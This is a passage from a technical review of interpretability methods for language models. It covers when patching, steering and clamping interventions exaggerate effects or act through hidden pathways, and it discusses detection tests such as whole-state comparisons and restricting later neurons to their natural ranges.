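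The choice between logits and flips depends partly on what a researcher wants to measure. Flips show whether a patch controls the model's answer. Logits can also detect a contribution too small to change the answer alone, and researchers need that sensitivity to study how several components combine. They can report both, but neither measure shows by itself whether the unpatched model uses the direction.

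Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues use different standards to judge whether a successful direction in the MLP represents name order, so more data of this kind would not settle the question. Wu and colleagues accept as an explanation any causal model that correctly predicts the results of a stated set of interventions. Makelov and colleagues want to know which parts produce the answer when nobody intervenes. By that standard, the −8% from the whole layer is evidence against the direction, however well its patch works. Their judgement also depends on the earlier circuit study being right about MLP 8. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) avoided relying on an earlier study in this way by planting pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models, so the researchers knew in advance which pathways a patch could open.

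## Tests for effects the model does not produce by itself

An intervention can change a model's answer without showing how the model normally produces its answer. This may be happening if copying part of a state has a larger effect than copying all of it, or if the intervention drives later layers into states that no natural input causes. A clamp and the matching residual addition share both risks, because they give later layers the same residual stream.

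### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Suppose a base run and a source run differ by Δ = (1, 1) at some site, and the output rises by 3 per unit along the first axis and falls by 2 per unit along the second. Copying only the first coordinate changes the output by +3, copying only the second changes it by −2, and copying both changes it by +1.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that effects add up in this way for any split of a state into orthogonal parts. The result holds to first order, which means that it treats the later layers' response as linear. If w is the gradient of the output with respect to the state, then

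w · Δ = w · Δ_1 + w · Δ_2 + …

A part's effect therefore exceeds the total effect exactly when the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the part contributes +3 and the rest contribute −2, so the total is +1.

It is tempting to conclude that the first coordinate carries the information and that the second belongs to a rival mechanism. But the split depends on the choice of axes. Patching along (1, 1)/√2, the direction in which the two runs differ, gives +1, and patching along the orthogonal direction gives 0. Copying the first coordinate alone moves the state by

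(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

The first term is half of the natural change and raises the output by 0.5. The second term is a movement that switching the inputs does not cause, and it raises the output by 2.5. Copying the second coordinate keeps the first term and reverses the second, which explains the negative effect of 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 without a separate mechanism.

The sum is only approximate when later layers are nonlinear. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the remainder the "interaction". For one component and everything that bypasses it, they show that the interaction is at most the product of the size of the change in the component, the size of the change in the bypass, and the curvature of the later computation. The interaction is zero if the later computation is linear apart from a constant.

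In one of their results on GPT-2 small's name task, replacing some attention heads' outputs had a larger effect than replacing all of them, even without a trained direction. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with outputs from a different prompt, the correct name's lead fell by 3.68 logits. It fell by more when they replaced only the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit.

For small groups of neurons, the sum of the single-neuron effects can predict the group's effect well. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured the effects of all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. In Qwen3-0.6B, the sum predicted the subset effects almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). In a second experiment on three other models, R² was between 0.84 and 0.90, and a subset's effect was typically about 80% of the sum.

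### How a training objective selects the excess

To find out where the excess comes from, Tanyel and Ayvaz began with the residual stream after the last block, at the final token, where the effect of the whole state is known exactly. Everything that affects the prediction passes through this state, so copying all of it from the source run reproduces that run's output. The resulting change is the total effect T, the same change that replacing the entire input produces.

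They trained single DAS directions at this site in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, covering 1,168 combinations of a model and a task. From the same starting directions, they compared two objectives:

- Cross-entropy rewards a higher probability for the source run's answer. It keeps doing so until that probability reaches 1, even if the source run itself is less certain.
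- A squared error aimed at T penalises any difference from the total effect, in either direction.

With cross-entropy as the objective, the median effect per model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, and the direction's effect exceeded T in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. With squared error, the median distance from T was 3.0%, so changing only the objective removed most of the excess.

In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B gives "great" a higher probability than "terrible" after the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Copying the whole final state from a negative review shifts the log odds between the two words. Copying only the direction trained with cross-entropy shifts them 3.0 times as far.

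The formula for the largest effect of a single direction, ½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖), explains why so large an excess is available. Dividing it by the whole-state effect w · Δ gives

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the change in the state and the direction that the output reads. The ratio is 1 at 0°, 1.5 at 60° and about 3.3 at 79.7°, the median angle that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured in tasks with two possible answers. The angle can be computed before any training, and in those tasks it predicted the maximum effect to within a median of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

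Another possible explanation is that the whole-state effect is too low because the source input also changes a second feature, which pushes the answer back and which a good direction would leave out. In several subject-verb agreement tasks, for example, the two subjects differ in both number and noun ("senators" and "minister"). Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differ only in number. The direction's effect still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task, and changing only the noun moved the output by 0.00 T on average.

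The excess did not occur in a version of the name task with twenty names, where even the best single direction stayed below T in every model.

### Excess inside the network

At earlier layers, copying the state at one token usually produces only part of T, so its effect has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for six small models. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and text region that the input change could reach. At 4,300 of them, the learned direction had an effect even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

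Much of the excess came from attention. A learned direction can make later tokens attend more strongly to the patched token, even where the natural difference between the inputs would not. Freezing all later attention weights at their base-run values removed 58% of the summed excess, while whole-state patches kept 90% of their summed effect.

The target of the objective mattered here too. Training with a squared error toward T still produced effects larger than the local whole-state effect, because a single site usually does not produce all of T. When the researchers used the local whole-state effect as the target instead, the learned effects ended up close to it.

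This affects how to interpret CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for finding directions by how strongly their patches change the output. At every published model size, DAS had a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. DAS also stayed ahead on the 19 affected tasks after Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code and retrained DAS at five model sizes.

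They then rebuilt the benchmark's measurements in six models and compared DAS with whole-state patching at the sites where DAS did best. The amount by which DAS exceeded whole-state patching at those sites accounted for all of its lead. Its high score therefore does not show that DAS located the relevant information more precisely.

### A check to report with a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned direction:

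1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site. Because a site may matter only in combination with another, also measure how much it adds when patched together with one other region of the text in the same layer, and use the more favourable setting.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
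3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also advise repeating the patch with attention frozen. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in multiples of T. The last row comes from a different sentence than the others.

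| Site | Learned direction | Whole state, best setting | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Final token, after the last block | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

The learned direction has about the same effect as the whole state at "sweet", but at "cherished" its effect is more than eight times as large and comes almost entirely through attention. The last two rows fall under step 3, as does the GPT-2 direction that removed 46.7% of a name's lead, compared with −8% for the whole MLP layer.

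The check compares only the sizes of effects, so a patch can pass it and still act through a route the model does not normally use. In the three-unit network, for example, the disputed direction had exactly the same effect as copying all three units. The reference can also be imperfect. Copying the state at one or two tokens mixes two runs, and in Pythia-410M such a patch changed the output by about 120% of T. If the model needs three or more regions together, the reference may be too low.

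Researchers who count only changed answers may miss an excess effect. When patching the whole state already produces the source answer on every pair, a direction with three times the effect gets the same perfect score.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues study interventions that push a model into states outside its natural range. They call these states divergent and ask when divergence undermines a conclusion drawn from the intervention.

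*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces. However, the theorem concerns exact equality, and a countable set of prompts can reach only a vanishing fraction of all possible vectors. An unreachable state may still be so close to a natural one that the difference has no practical effect.

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, as when a change to the hidden vector lies in the kernel of W_out. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Whether divergence counts as pernicious depends on the claim being tested. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model normally works this way, but not the claim that the intervention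 can control the model.

One of their examples uses a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. The third unit computes

ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − x_3 − x_4)

The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit is zero on all four. To turn B into A, a researcher might add a steering vector equal to the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the third unit rises to 0.5, and the network answers A. The other two units are zero, so this answer comes entirely through a hidden pathway that no natural input uses. The same vector also changes the second B input to A, but through the first unit, which is active on one of the natural A inputs.

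A hidden pathway can also have effects that do not appear on the test prompts. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that the third unit's leftover activity does not change the answer in some contexts but switches it to a third class in others. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context.

They also prove that copying individual neurons from one natural state into another always gives a natural state only if the set of natural states contains every combination of the values that the neurons take separately. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but always sum to 1. Copying the first value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which never occurs, even though each neuron can reach 1 separately. Neurons in the same MLP read the same input, so their activations are often related, and clamping a neuron to an ordinary value does not guarantee an ordinary hidden vector.

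As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the objective of DAS. It pulls the patched state ĥ towards h*, the average of natural states that have the properties the patch is supposed to create:

½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without lowering the share of patches that gave the intended answer. In a synthetic task, applying a version of the loss only to the relevant directions reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. This version also worked better on classes absent from training. But the loss penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence, and the researchers say that a smaller distance does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

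### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions relied on a hidden pathway, so a method for detecting those interventions is hard to test. Liu and Chen solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding such pathways to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Each pathway starts with a unit that reads a direction u in the normalised input x of a later MLP:

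a = ReLU(u · x − b)

Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of these prompts and does not change the model's answers. If an intervention pushes u · x above the threshold, the unit activates and can affect the output. The researchers can switch the planted pathways off to find out which answers depend on them. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the desired answer but the answer reverts when the planted pathways are switched off.

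The tests consisted of 1,405,500 interventions, most of them on two tasks. One was subject-verb agreement, which meant choosing "are" or "is" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". The other was choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". The tests used a third task, the name task, only in models without planted pathways.

Liu and Chen tested whether a patched state's distance from natural states can reveal a wrong mechanism. They used the distance to the nearest natural state and a local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a genuine one. On the gender task, both distances had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to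 be closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change a decision after a small movement, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. They chose how strongly the planted pathways affect the output, so a natural hidden pathway might not show the same reversal. The result still refutes the assumption that an intervention is safe if the movement is small.

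### Restricting later neurons to their natural ranges

Instead of measuring distance at the patched site, Liu and Chen test whether the new answer depends on unusual activity in later layers. They call the measure Hidden-Pathway Contribution. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group them by answer. For each group, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
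2. Run the intervention and record the answer and its margin, the difference between the logits of the two possible answers.
3. Run the same intervention again, but move every later neuron that leaves its range for that answer back to the nearest limit. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer reads the corrected stream.
4. Measure how much of the margin disappears, and divide the loss by the typical margin on natural prompts.

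Suppose the intervention gives "are" a lead of 4 logits over "is", and a typical natural margin is 3. If "are" still leads by 3 after the range restriction, its lead has fallen by 1 and the score is 1/3. If "is" now leads by 1, the change is 5 logits and the score is about 1.7, so the original answer depended on activity outside the natural ranges.

The range restriction is a set of clamps, but unlike an ordinary clamp, each one changes its neuron's activation only when that activation is outside the range.

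When planted pathways drove single neurons outside their natural ranges, the test separated successes that used the wrong mechanism from genuine ones with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 in all four models. Harmless divergence in directions that later layers ignore does not affect the score. In a small synthetic network, at a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful cases, the test flagged none of the harmless ones, whereas the distance measures flagged more than 90% of them.

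The AUROCs are high partly because these pathways create exactly the kind of activity that the test is meant to detect. Liu and Chen therefore built a harder set. They spread each pathway's effect over 128 neurons and kept every neuron within its usual range, so that only the combination was unnatural. The AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2, it was 0.94 on agreement but only 0.54 on gender.

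The theorem about copying individual neurons explains this weakness. The range restriction keeps the activations in a box whose sides are the neurons' separate ranges, but natural states usually fill only part of that box. For the two neurons that always sum to 1, the state (1, 1) lies within both ranges, so the restriction does not change it. A later unit that computes ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 1) would still respond to it.

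To detect unusual combinations, Liu and Chen first projected each layer's activations onto a flat approximation of nearby natural activations. The projection raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. But it did not help enough on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48) or GPT-2 (0.57), so the problem remains open.

The experiments also show how easily training finds hidden pathways. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes went through the pathways that drive single neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in GPT-2's later layers, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, and the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they also barred DAS from using the model's genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes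 on this task still relied on those pathways.

### How common the problem is in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the range test to the four models without planted pathways. They counted a success as relying on out-of-range activity if its score exceeded 1, meaning the range restriction removed more than a typical natural margin. For whole-state patches, average-difference steering and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models met this criterion.

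Results differed for a restricted version of DAS, which excluded the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the directions in which states vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction of variation excluded, none of the 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on subject-verb agreement relied on it, as did 47 of 155 with four main directions excluded. These are about 30% of successes but only about 2% of all attempts, because restricted DAS succeeded in just 6% of attempts.

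All of these cases occurred when the researchers patched the final token at layer 20. Ordinary DAS had 2 such cases among 808 successes there, and whole-state patching had none. The cases involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range, rather than normally silent ones. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because no planted pathway confirms the diagnosis. Restricting neurons can also make later layers compensate, which may distort the lost margin.

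The 0.8% figure does not show that hidden pathways are rare in general. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that drove single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that relied on unusual combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways through attention or at other tokens. In the two largest models, it covered only every second MLP layer.

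The low prevalence does not conflict with the very common excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, because the two tests detect different problems. After the last block, no MLP neurons remain for the range test to restrict, so a direction there can have three times the total effect and still score zero. Passing one test therefore does not make the other unnecessary.

### Applying the tests to one neuron

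If a researcher copies a neuron's activation from a source run, the whole-state comparison applies directly. The researcher compares the effect with that of copying the entire hidden layer from the same run.

A clamp to a constant such as zero has no source run, so it has no whole-state reference. A researcher can instead compare its effect with that of setting the neuron to values it takes on other inputs. Yavuz did this for 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that appeared to help answer questions about capitals. Zeroing all 12 reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and neither did giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions. Their typical activation had a magnitude of 2.53 and deviated from its average by only 0.12 between questions, so zeroing such a neuron changes its contribution about twenty times as much as a different question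 typically would. The correct answer's lead depends partly on the neurons' nearly constant output, but the experiment gives no evidence that they identify the capital.

Clamping a neuron to zero can also be a trivial change, because zero may be an ordinary value for it. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), neurons that respond differently to English had average activations on English text within about half a standard deviation of zero. Zeroing them caused no detectable damage on English text, while setting them to their average for other languages, about 1.5 standard deviations away, had the full effect. Readers who see only the clamp value c, without the neuron's natural distribution, may therefore not be able to tell whether the clamp is extreme or trivial.

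Large values often produce the most striking demonstrations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024, reposted in 2026) reports clamping learned features of Claude 3 Sonnet rather than neurons. Interesting results usually required values outside the observed range, but extreme values made the model repeat itself or produce nonsense. Chawla and Dhiman found a similar limit when they edited a single neuron. Up to a dose of 0.4, larger increases generally made the chat character more distant. At 0.5, the character became no more distant and its replies became vaguer. Such edits can still be useful for control, but the farther c lies from natural values, the weaker the evidence about the neuron's normal role.

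The range test applies to a clamp at any value if the task has two possible answers. A researcher runs the clamp, restricts later neurons to their natural ranges, and measures how much margin is lost. The matching residual addition gives the same score, but a distance measured on the hidden vector h can differ between the two edits. Grant and colleagues' loss helps little with a single neuron, because the direction is fixed and only c can be trained.

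Recording the logits of both answers separately also helps. In three other models, Yavuz asked two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Copying 12 neurons from the simpler question about the film's main character often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. It typically raised the intermediate answer's logit by 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7, so it did more than damage the correct answer. But part of the effect did not depend on the copied content, because copying the same neurons from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the correct answer's lead, with medians of 85% to 92%.

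*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends another control, which is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. This resembles the random-MLP test from the name task, but here the whole network is random. It does not show whether a particular clamp acted through the trained model's normal route.

None of these controls shows that a neuron is the only one that can produce the effect. In the two-step experiment, the full group of 12 neurons changed the preferred answer for 28 question-model pairs. In 17 of those pairs, two non-overlapping subsets of the group could each change the answer alone.
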